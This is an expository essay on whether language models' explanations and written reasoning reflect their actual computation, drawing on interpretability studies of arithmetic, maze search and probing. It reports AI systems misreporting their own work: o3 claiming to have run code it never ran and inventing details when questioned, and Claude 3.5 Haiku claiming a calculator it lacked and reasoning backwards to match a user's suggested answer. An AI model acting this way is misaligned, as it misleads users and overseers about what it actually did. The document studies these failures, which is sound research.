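Which algorithm a network learns depends largely on how much it can use attention, which can multiply quantities together. The Pizza doesn't need multiplication. A network can approximately double an angle t using absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened the attention, networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza. These two algorithms aren't the only possibilities. Only 34% of the one-layer networks in their main experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers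 didn't work out what the others do.

### How different is different?

Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both calculate the same geometric function in different steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

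These claims are compatible with the tests above because they describe the networks in less detail. "I put the numbers on circles and found the position of their sum" would be accurate for either network. "I multiplied their coordinates" would be accurate only for the Clock, and "I took the point halfway between them" only for the Pizza. Similarly, all the sorting networks repeatedly look for the next larger number, so an explanation that mentioned only this would be correct for either of the two solutions. A vague explanation is easier to get right, so an examiner should consider how many rival methods it would fit before giving it much credit.

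### A shortcut in base 8

In full language models, a wrong method can also produce many right answers. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so one carries at 8 instead of 10. In 25 + 16, the last digits add up to eleven, which is one eight and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 43, whereas in base 10 it would be 41.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2-9B prompts that contained 32 worked sums in base 8 and one to solve, but didn't mention the base. They tested 100 sums of each of three types. When the last digits add up to less than 8, base-10 addition gives the right answer, and the model got 93 right. When they add up to 8 or 9, both digits of the base-10 answer need correcting, and the model got 16 right. When they add up to 10 or more, only the last digit needs correcting, and the model got 14 right. Most of its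 wrong answers were the base-10 answer.

Overall accuracy would hide this, because 36 of the 64 possible pairs of last digits add up to less than 8. A model that ignored the examples and added in base 10 would score about 56% if all pairs were equally common. At the rates Ye, Jia and Ren measured, Gemma would score about 59%.

They also have evidence from inside the model. In earlier experiments with sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, they found six attention heads that add the extra 1. When they replaced these heads' output in the base-8 task with the heads' output from ordinary addition, the model gave the base-10 answer to all 300 sums. This suggests that the model adds in base 10 and then sometimes makes a late adjustment. It doesn't apply the adjustment under the right conditions.

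Two years earlier, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, had GPT-4 look at base-8 sums and write instructions for solving them. One rule it produced was to add 2 to the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 50, and 22 if either is 50 or more. GPT-4 was describing a pattern in examples, not its own method, but its rule makes a useful third candidate:

| Sum | Base-10 addition | Base-8 addition | GPT-4's rule |
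|---|---|---|---|
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 98 |

The first two sums separate base-10 addition from the others but can't distinguish GPT-4's rule from true base-8 addition, however many similar sums an examiner includes. The third sum can distinguish those two, because 98 isn't a number in base 8, but it can't distinguish base-8 from base-10 addition, so an examiner needs both kinds of sum.

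### Choosing inputs for an audit

The same approach works for checking an explanation. The examiner lists the methods a model might be using, finds inputs on which those methods would lead to different errors, and compares the model's errors with those its stated method would produce. Suppose Gemma's explanation is that it carries whenever a column reaches 8. If so, it should answer 43 to 25 + 16, apart from occasional slips. A single answer of 41 could be such a slip, but base-10 answers on 83 out of 100 sums of this type would show that the explanation is wrong.

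Random inputs are often poor at showing which algorithm a model uses, because the inputs that would reveal it are rare. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes small transformers that sort four numbers perfectly on lists like those in training but struggle to compare numbers of different lengths, or numbers that differ only in the fourth digit. Two random numbers seldom share their first three digits, so a transformer can do very well on random lists without learning to compare the fourth.

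The complete Clock and Pizza networks both answer every sum correctly, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart on any input. The same is true of the two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to 10. The approach also depends on the list of candidate algorithms, since a model may use a method that nobody has thought of.

The small sorting networks output only numbers, so nobody can ask them how they sort. Language models can answer that question, but there appears to be no study that asks one how it sorted a list and then checks the answer. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) measured only how well seven language models sort. The closest work is *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024), which had GPT-3.5-Turbo carry out eight named sorting procedures on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. The model's accuracy had little to do with the procedure's complexity, which the researchers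 took as a sign that the model wasn't following the procedure.

They also noticed that the model tended to skip repeated numbers, which suggests a way to make the missing comparison. Insertion sort, one of the eight procedures, takes each number in turn and moves it to its place, so it never loses one. A method that always looks for the next larger number would skip the second of two 7s. If a model said it had used insertion sort but regularly dropped repeats, the errors would be evidence against its explanation. They wouldn't establish that it had searched for the next larger number, since they could have other causes. The researchers guess that the model skips repeats because it has learned that repeated numbers in a sequence are improbable.

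## Asking a model how it did a sum

The best-known comparison of a model's explanation with its internals used one two-digit sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1", and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is how schools teach addition. But the researchers, who also work at Anthropic, had already traced how Haiku adds these numbers and found a different method.

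### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced one particular output. Because they expected single neurons to mix unrelated jobs, they first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million units called features. Only a small fraction of the features are active at any time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output, then dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by suppressing or swapping features in that model and observing what changed.

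Addition suits this method because researchers can check what a feature responds to in every case. They recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of these sums, a feature for totals near 92 forms a diagonal band, while a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 forms regularly spaced dots.

In the graph for 36 + 59, two main pathways run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly. Its features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which represents one entry in a memorized addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

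The two pathways can give the answer only when combined. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one. Here the estimate, 92, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The pathways resemble the number line and the circle of period 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J.

The researchers also tested the pathways separately. When they suppressed the features for the ending 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column, and the estimate hardly changed. Suppressing the size features disturbed the estimate but didn't change the last digit. The account isn't exact, however. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the ending 9 should have given 92, as if Haiku had added 6 and 6, but it gave 91.

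Haiku also uses the same lookup-table feature when no sum is written out. In a list of references, the feature helped it predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and these numbers end in 9 and 6, like those in the original sum. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

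The researchers had drawn the first graph for a bare prompt, "calc: 36+59=", and Haiku might have used another method in conversation. They therefore traced the answer again in the exchange where a user asked Haiku to explain itself, and found the same set of features. This rules out the possibility that Haiku carried the 1 when a user asked the question in words. But they traced only the number 95, not the words of the explanation, so the experiment doesn't show why Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1.

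### The explanation, claim by claim

Haiku's explanation contains several claims, and some do better than others.

| Haiku's claim | What the researchers found | Match |
|---|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 | A lookup-table feature responds to these two endings | Yes |
| This made 15 | The feature leads to "ends in 5", without the 10 | In part |
| It carried the 1 | The size estimate settles the tens digit | Depends on what "carried" means |
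| It added 3, 5 and 1 | The estimate uses numbers near 36 and 60, not their tens digits | No |
| It did the ones, then the tens | The two pathways run in parallel | No |

Haiku also left out the estimate, which does half the work.

The claim about carrying is the hardest to grade. In school addition, the carry makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8. Haiku's method also gets the 9, because its estimate covers both numbers in full. Carrying usually means passing an intermediate result from one column to the next, and the graph contains no such step. "I carried the 1" is true if it means only that Haiku allowed for the ones adding up to more than 10, but that is true of every method that gets the sum right, so the user would learn nothing about Haiku's method from it.

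The two are easy to confuse inside a network too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analysing networks, looked for a carry in a Llama model by swapping activity between sums. A carry seemed to appear in the middle layers, but in the sums used, it always went together with the tens digit of the answer, so the activity probably represented that digit.

A better test would substitute last digits that change whether there is a carry. The swaps in Haiku didn't do this. The endings 9 and 9 also produce a carry, so school addition would give 98 as well. If the researchers had substituted the endings 1 and 2, school addition would predict 83, while an estimate near 92 combined with a last digit of 3 would give 93.

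*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a test of this kind on other models. The researchers changed the activity for the units digit so that the new digits should produce a carry, then checked whether the tens digit also rose, giving 582, for example, instead of 572. They concluded that the circuits for different digits work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. A model like that may well have a step that counts as carrying, so the explanation that was wrong about Haiku could be roughly right about another model that gives the same answer in the same words.

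### One exchange with one model

All this comes from a single exchange with a model released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say their selection is biased towards what their tools can find. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small part of what the model does.

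The evidence for the two pathways is fairly strong because changing them changed the answer, but the evidence against a carry is weaker because it rests on not finding one. The features reproduce the model's activity imperfectly, and the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given rather than explaining them. The analysis could have missed a carry for either reason. So it is safer to conclude that Haiku left out something important than that it made up every step it described.

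Other researchers could repeat the comparison. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version of the method for open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, describes replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. However, no published study appears to have repeated the 36 + 59 exchange on a newer model, tracing the sum and then checking the explanation. One reason may be the labour involved. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

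Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to start with, since Feucht and colleagues have already worked out in some detail how it finds the month six months after August. Researchers would only have to ask it how it got February, and repeat the test many times with many other starting months.

Newer commercial models are harder to test this way because their training data probably include descriptions of the famous 36 + 59 case. If such a model's explanation describes estimating the size of the sum and working out the last digit separately, it might be repeating those descriptions of Haiku, and so could be accurate without being grounded.

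### Why it described school addition

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. For addition itself, training adjusted its weights until it produced correct answers, without specifying the internal steps or requiring them to match its explanations.

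This is plausible, and it implies that Haiku would have given the same explanation whatever method it had used, but one exchange can't confirm that. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that when an explanation leaves out a known cause, the computation behind the explanation may never have used information about that cause, or may have used the information without putting it into words. The text looks the same in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues' remark that the model lacks "metacognitive" insight into its adding therefore goes somewhat beyond what they tested.

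Haiku may also have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) observes that people seldom explain their behaviour by describing its mechanism, and often justify it instead. A teacher who asks "how did you get that?" usually wants to see working that supports the answer. Haiku's reply is good working of this kind, because every step is correct and anyone can use it to check that 36 + 59 is 95.

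The words "I added" and "carried" describe past actions, but people also phrase justifications that way, so the wording doesn't show whether Haiku was describing its method or justifying its answer. An experimenter could ask Haiku what it did before it wrote 95, and make clear that the question isn't about how to check the answer. If Haiku still said it had carried the 1, the defence that it was only justifying its answer would be much weaker. Lindsey and colleagues report only one wording of the question. Even if the reply was a justification, a user who took it as a description of Haiku's method would have been misled.

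People's accounts of their own mental arithmetic are also incomplete. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) compares a model's direct answers to the way a person can produce the result of a simple sum without any conscious steps. Most adults know at once that 6 + 9 is 15 but don't know how their brain retrieved it. No person can list the neurons involved in adding, so it would be unreasonable to expect Haiku to list its features.

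But Haiku was wrong about its strategy, not about details of that kind. A person could deliberately estimate the total and fix the last digit, then describe doing so afterwards. Someone who adds 60 to 36 and takes off 1 can usually say so, and wouldn't normally claim to have carried the 1.

But Haiku did all this within one forward pass, so the process may be more like recalling that 6 + 9 is 15 than following a plan. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) distinguishes brain activity that people can describe and control from automatic processing that they can't. The research paper it summarizes, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applies a similar distinction to models. If Haiku's estimate was automatic in this sense, asking Haiku about it was like asking a person how they keep their balance. Haiku's mistake would then be giving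 a confident answer when the correct one was "I don't know."

### Could any language model explain itself?

Sarkar argues that the problem is more fundamental than training, and that language models can't explain their own output at all. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts text that suits the request. That text can't reflect the mechanism behind the answer unless the model has access to whatever produced it, such as its parameters and internal activity, while writing the explanation. In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they remain outside the output they are supposed to explain.

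The argument depends on the claim about access, which is too strong for transformers. Through attention, the passes that write the explanation can draw on the internal activity that produced the 95, so information about the estimate could reach them. The explanation does come from a separate run of the model, but that alone proves little, because people also explain an answer using later brain activity than the activity that produced it.

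A model's access to its earlier computation is limited. Each layer of a transformer can read earlier positions only as they were at the same depth in the network. If a result appears in one of the last layers, only the last layers of later passes can read it, and few layers remain to turn it into words. The access also isn't much use unless the model has learned to use it, and training to predict what people write about arithmetic does little to teach a model to draw on its own calculations. Sarkar's argument is therefore a reason to distrust explanations like Haiku's, but it doesn't show that better ones are impossible.

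Even if the argument were sound, it would rule out only grounded explanations. A model might still explain itself accurately, for example by recalling facts about itself that it learned in training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this possibility for models that researchers had trained to make choices and that could then report fairly accurately what they gave weight to. Such a model could report how it generally decides without monitoring any particular decision.

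Experiments have so far given mixed results on whether models use the access they have. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered parts of the computation in eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and tested whether the models' answers carried information about the change. It included sham runs with nothing altered, so that a model that always reported a change would score no better than chance. After more than 78,000 measurements, it concluded that no model reported the changes well enough to count as detecting them. Lederman and Mahowald, by contrast, found that large open models can notice an inserted pattern, though often without identifying it. The results may differ because of the size of the models, how the researchers altered them, or how they asked the question. One clear success would count for more than many failures as a reply to Sarkar, who claims that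 no model can do it.

Eftekharizadeh looked for this kind of access in models' explanations. Four models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models, at most 1.8% of the explanations gave the hint as the reason, and in the fourth 6.4% did.

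To test whether the explanations nevertheless drew on the hint, Eftekharizadeh altered the models' activity while they were explaining. The most promising result came from a pattern of activity that identified almost perfectly which option the hint had named. Changing this pattern shifted the model's next-word predictions towards a different hint. But changing a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, produced a shift 61 to 76% as large, so most of the effect didn't depend on the hint's content. The fourth model passed the corresponding test on one measure, but this result is hard to interpret because the real and control changes weren't equally large. Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the hint is "not established", and stresses that this is different from showing that there is none.

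### Code that never ran

Some explanations are much easier to check because they mention an action the model could not have taken. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Transluce, a research lab that audits AI systems, tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it a tool for running code. The model still often said that it had run Python code to get its answers. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat and copied the result across. When users questioned such claims, it tended to invent more details to defend them.

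Nobody had to look inside the network to know that these claims were false. They are also false at every level of description, whereas Haiku's claim about carrying is true at some level. However, the audit shows only what o3 didn't do, not how it reached its answers.

o3's false claims may have a similar origin to Haiku's. Haiku described how people usually do such a sum, and o3 described what a programmer would do, or what o3 would do with the right tools, since the released version could run Python. o3 also seems to make more claims in general. In a test of factual questions about people, OpenAI found that it made more claims than its predecessor o1, and so more correct and more false ones.

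Transluce suggested a further cause that bears on Sarkar's argument. With models like o3, the system removes the chain of thought before the user's next message. When the user then asks how the model got its result, the model has no access to that reasoning and can only guess or say that it doesn't know. A developer could fix this by keeping the chain of thought available in later turns. A log of the tools the model used would be enough to check its claims about running code.

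## Checking written reasoning against a known procedure

Haiku explained its answer to 36 + 59 only after giving it, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. When a task has a known procedure, a program can check each written step. But a model can write correct steps without using them, or rely on wrong ones, so researchers have to test separately whether the steps are valid and whether the answer depends on them.

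### A search that a program can check

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard procedure for finding the shortest path through a maze. It keeps an open list of cells it has found a route to but hasn't explored. For each cell it adds g, the number of steps from the start, to h, an estimate of the steps still to go. In a grid, h is usually the distance to the goal along rows and columns, ignoring walls. A* explores the cell with the lowest total, puts its free neighbours on the open list, and closes the cell so it won't be explored again. It stops when it closes the goal.

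Suppose a grid has three columns and three rows, both numbered from 0. The start is at (0, 0), the goal is at (2, 0), and a wall fills the cell between them.

| Cell closed | g | h | Total | Cells added to the open list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) with total 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 | (1, 1) with total 4, (0, 2) with total 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | (2, 1) with total 4, (1, 2) with total 6 |
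| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | (2, 0) with total 4, (2, 2) with total 6 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | None, because this is the goal |

The route goes round the wall in four steps. A* never explores the cells in the last row, because another cell always has a lower total.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) taught small language models to write out this search for 30-by-30 mazes. The models used the design of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, cut down to about 380 million, and were trained from random weights on mazes alone. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, the full A* trace and the resulting route. In the trace, a line such as "close 1 1 c2 c2" means that the search closed cell (1, 1), with g and h both equal to 2.

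One program checks the route, which is correct if every move goes to a neighbouring free cell and the last one reaches the goal. Another program replays the trace and rejects it at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the one the model gives. A* differs from other searches in always closing the open cell with the lowest total, but the published list of errors doesn't include breaking this rule, so a valid trace is a legal search that may not be an A* search.

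The researchers trained one model on mazes with exactly one route between any two cells, and another on grids with walls scattered at random. On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the first model gave a correct route 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those routes came with a valid trace. For the second model, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. Repeating the second model's training gave a valid-trace figure of 58.9%, but this may be a share of all answers rather than of correct ones, because on every kind of maze the repeat's valid-trace figure is just below its share of correct routes. If so, the figure comparable to 81.1% would be about 91%.

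Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that neither a valid trace nor a correct answer is a reliable sign of the other. The first model's results on familiar mazes only weakly support this. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a single slip makes it invalid, so 97.7% is close agreement. A slip also doesn't prove that the model ignored the rest of its search.

Harder mazes give better evidence. The researchers trained another model on mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it gave a correct route only 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those routes had a valid trace. Longer traces can be expected to contain more errors, but nearly half of the correct routes came after a search that broke at least one rule.

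In other cases the trace was legal, but the model answered with a different route from the one the trace led to. This happened in 8.2% of the first model's answers across five kinds of maze. For those answers, the model can't simply have copied the route from its search.

The first model also failed to search properly on unfamiliar mazes. On mazes like those in training, the length of its traces closely matched the ranking of how many steps A* would have needed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On grids with scattered walls, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers gave it 100 grids without a maze, where any working search would succeed, it solved 5 and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. It had learned to imitate A* on one kind of maze without learning the algorithm itself.

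### Traces from the wrong maze

In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each example had a maze and its correct route but a search trace from some other maze. Models trained on these examples produced no valid traces. The searches they wrote were irrelevant to the maze they were given, and usually started from the wrong cell or ran into walls.

Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces, or better. On mazes with a single route, the model trained on swapped traces gave a correct route 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on routes alone. On grids with scattered walls, the success rates were 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct traces.

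A search trace from a different maze can't show the route through the one the model was given, so these models must have found the route inside the network. It isn't clear why writing an irrelevant trace first should help. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens act like an addition to the prompt that makes the problem more like what the model saw in training. They also found that swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it. They suggest that it matters more for traces to be consistent than to be meaningful.

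The experiment shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace without using what the trace means. It doesn't show that the models trained on correct traces ignored theirs, because those are different networks and may work differently, as the sorting networks did. To find out whether a particular model uses its trace, a researcher would have to change a step and see whether the route changes.

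The result also looks different in a larger model already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 mazes with the traces written in English. The table shows the share of correct routes after each kind of training.

| Model and test mazes | Routes only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, familiar mazes | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
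| Small model, mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The researchers consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because Qwen3-8B did far better after training on swapped traces than before any training on mazes. But it did slightly better after training on routes alone, so the swapped traces brought no benefit. Correct traces did help on the mazes with long corridors, where every correct route also came with a valid trace. On cave-like mazes, however, training on routes alone worked best, with 61.5%, against 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped ones. The content of the traces therefore seems to affect this model's performance, though not always for the better.

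### Rewarding the answer alone

Developers often finish training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, usually regardless of the reasoning text. Valmeekam and colleagues finished training their small models this way on another 10,000 mazes.

The model trained on single-route mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6% correct routes, and its traces stayed about as valid. The model trained on scattered walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all mazes with both a correct route and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, so new correct answers with invalid traces explain only part of the decline.

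The swapped-trace model trained on single-route mazes reached 99.5% on that kind of maze after the same training, but still produced no valid traces. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't fix traces that are unrelated to the problem, and it can make relevant traces worse. Large reasoning models also go through this kind of training, but they start with broad knowledge of how people reason in words, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size for them.

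### When does the model work out B?

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used simple algebra problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", to study when pretrained models do their calculations. After three worked examples, a model restates the equations and then writes B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6. The researchers wanted to know whether the model has already worked out the 5 when it starts writing. If so, the chain of thought would partly be reporting a finished calculation.

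They trained a separate probe for each token and each layer to read the value of A or B from the model's activity. They considered a value worked out once a probe could read it with more than 90% accuracy. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the probes read B with 99.7% accuracy, but they read A, which takes two steps to work out, with only 54.7% accuracy. The researchers concluded that models solve single-step parts while reading the question ("think-to-talk") and do the rest while writing ("talk-to-think").

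The published version, retitled *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), concludes instead that the model computes all the results it needs while writing the chain of thought. The probes read B with only 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9% before the chain of thought, but both values became readable once the model was writing it.

The probable reason is a change in how they tested the probes. All values in these problems are single digits, and only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits have a single-digit result. In 10,000 training problems, each would appear about 90 times. A probe could learn that the activity for "2 + 3" goes with the label 5, even if the model had encoded the two numbers without adding them. In the published version, the training and test problems have no such expressions in common, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing them.

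The same change reversed a second finding. Some problems included a variable C that the model didn't need for the answer. In the preprint, the probes read C with 99.1% accuracy before the chain of thought, and the researchers inferred that models calculate everything, useful or not. In the published version, the probes read C with 43.7% accuracy, and the researchers suggest that models efficiently skip what they don't need. Both inferences are unsafe because the results depend so much on how the probe was trained to read the value.

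Even 50.5% is well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so some information about B is present early. The model may have partly worked out B, or the probe may be doing part of the sum from the two digits. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Every token that Merin varied in a question, including an irrelevant colour word, changed the activity at the end of the question, so a probe there can use the original digits.

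### Which text the answer follows

Kudo and colleagues also intervened on the activity, with more informative results. In the preprint, they took activity from the end of the equation B = 2 + 3 and inserted it into a problem with B = 2 + 4. When the model then wrote its own chain of thought, its final answer always matched the inserted activity. The part they replaced included the token for the changed digit, so the model could have computed B early, or it could have read a 3 there and done the addition later.

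They then repeated the experiment but forced the model to keep the original chain of thought, with B = 2 + 4. The final answer matched the written text in all 2,000 problems. If the model had an early value of B, it didn't use that value when the text gave a different one.

The published version replaces the model's activity one equation at a time. Changing the activity within the chain of thought affected the answer, but changing it in the question had little effect once the chain was in place. Each result depended mainly on the most recent equation with the relevant information. For B = 5, that was the restated B = 2 + 3 just before it, and for A = 1 + 5 it was the line that gave B as 5. Kudo and colleagues call such a chain faithful, meaning that the model works out its results while writing and that the final answer depends on what it wrote.

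In this sense the claim is well supported for these problems, but it is modest. The prompt taught the models to write every intermediate result, so a model can read the 5 from "A = 1 + 5" and has little need to get it from anywhere else. The chain also doesn't show how the network turns 2 + 3 into 5, which the studies of addition try to recover.

Merin tested whether models carry the value of B forward when they answer such problems directly, without a chain of thought. Merin replaced all the activity at the five tokens between B's equation and the point just before the answer with activity from another problem. If the model were storing B there, its answer should have changed to fit the other problem's B. This happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs of problems, while replacing the activity at one of the original digits changed the answer as expected in 88% to 90%. The model apparently keeps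 the numbers and combines them late, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues' published conclusion. It may still prepare the final answer slightly in advance, since the replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs where the two answers differed. Merin's tests can't show whether the model works out B beforehand when it does write a chain of thought.

### Carries in the text and in the network

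School addition has a similar intermediate result, the carry, which a model may hold internally, write down, or both. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looks for the carry both inside the model and in what it writes. It uses Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in versions saved from three successive stages of its later training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second trains it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and the third uses reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

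Probes found limited information about carries inside the model. At the end of the question, they correctly identified whether a column receives a carry 71% to 74% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would be correct 57% of the time. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes' accuracy was between 57% and 61%, barely better than that baseline.

The study then tried to change a carry. In 2345 + 1238 = 3583, for example, the units add up to 13, so 1 is carried to the tens. Removing only that carry should change the tens digit from 8 to 7 and give 3573. The intervention wouldn't count as a success if other digits changed too.

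The first method learned from 1,024 pairs of problems which part of the activity to swap, and chose about half of it. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) with the model from the first stage and eight pairs (12.5%) with the final model. The second method replaced all the activity at one layer for the eight tokens just before the model worked out the column, and never produced the predicted answer. Pushing the activity in the direction the probes had found didn't work either.

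These failures don't show that the model has no carry. It might spread the information over more tokens or layers than the experiments covered, or reread the carry from the working if it is already written there. But the claim that Olmo 3 internally carries the 1 has no causal support, even though probes can partly read the carry.

The written carries are easier to test, because an experimenter can stop later tokens from attending to a sentence and see what changes. Statements that use a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", affected the model's later predictions more after the second and third stages than after the first. When the model continued its own reasoning, blocking one such statement did little more damage than blocking a random one, but the sentence before it often gives the carry too. Blocking both sentences lowered the final model's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking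 a random pair of statements lowered it to 78.6%.

The model from the first stage did about equally badly without the pair of carry statements, at 57.1%, and better without a random pair, at 89.3%. The evidence that later training makes written carries more important therefore comes mainly from predictions on a fixed text. Blocking the pair also disturbed digits in other columns, so the lost carry may not be the only cause of the errors. The second-stage model was also sensitive to carry statements, but its reasoning didn't make it more accurate, which shows that a model can depend on its written steps without benefiting from them.

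A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer. It used ten sums that both the first-stage model and the final model answered correctly without writing any reasoning, but that the first-stage model got wrong when it wrote its reasoning out. When given that complete wrong reasoning and left to finish, the first-stage model repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final model did so seven times.

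Interrupting the reasoning has a similar effect. On 100 sums of two or four digits, the final model got 98% right with no written reasoning. When it was stopped two-thirds of the way through its reasoning and asked for the answer, it got only 17% right, compared with 95% after the complete reasoning. The unfinished text probably makes the model more likely to answer with a partial result, such as the sum of a single column. A model that could give the final answer at the start therefore doesn't necessarily hold it throughout, which is a reason for caution when a probe finds that answer before the first word of reasoning.

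### One square root and two cosines

In all these experiments, the researchers test how the text affects the answer. The Anthropic researchers who traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied what inside the model had produced a written step. They drew attribution graphs for three chains of thought, each with a step that Haiku had to calculate.

In the first example, Haiku had to compute the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it found the square root of 64, which is 8, and used this to write 0.8, so the written step matches a calculation the model performed.

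In the second, Haiku needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to be using a calculator it didn't have, much as o3 claimed to have run code. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and think Haiku guessed. They can't rule out some computation that the graph doesn't show, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

In the third, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote a cosine of about 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. According to the graph, it worked backwards from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to a cosine that would give the user's answer. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so someone who checked the step only roughly might accept 0.8.

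The researchers confirmed this account in two ways. First, they suppressed the features for the user's 4, the 5 or the division, which made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. Second, they changed the number the user suggested, and Haiku's reasoning then ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, by contrast, Haiku kept getting 8 whatever the user suggested. The second test requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone can try it on a commercial model.

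The researchers tested only one model on three prompts, which they chose with a good idea of what they would find. They also couldn't explain why Haiku turned to the user's answer. But the examples show that the same model can write similar-looking steps by calculating, by guessing and by working backwards.

### When the written steps do the work

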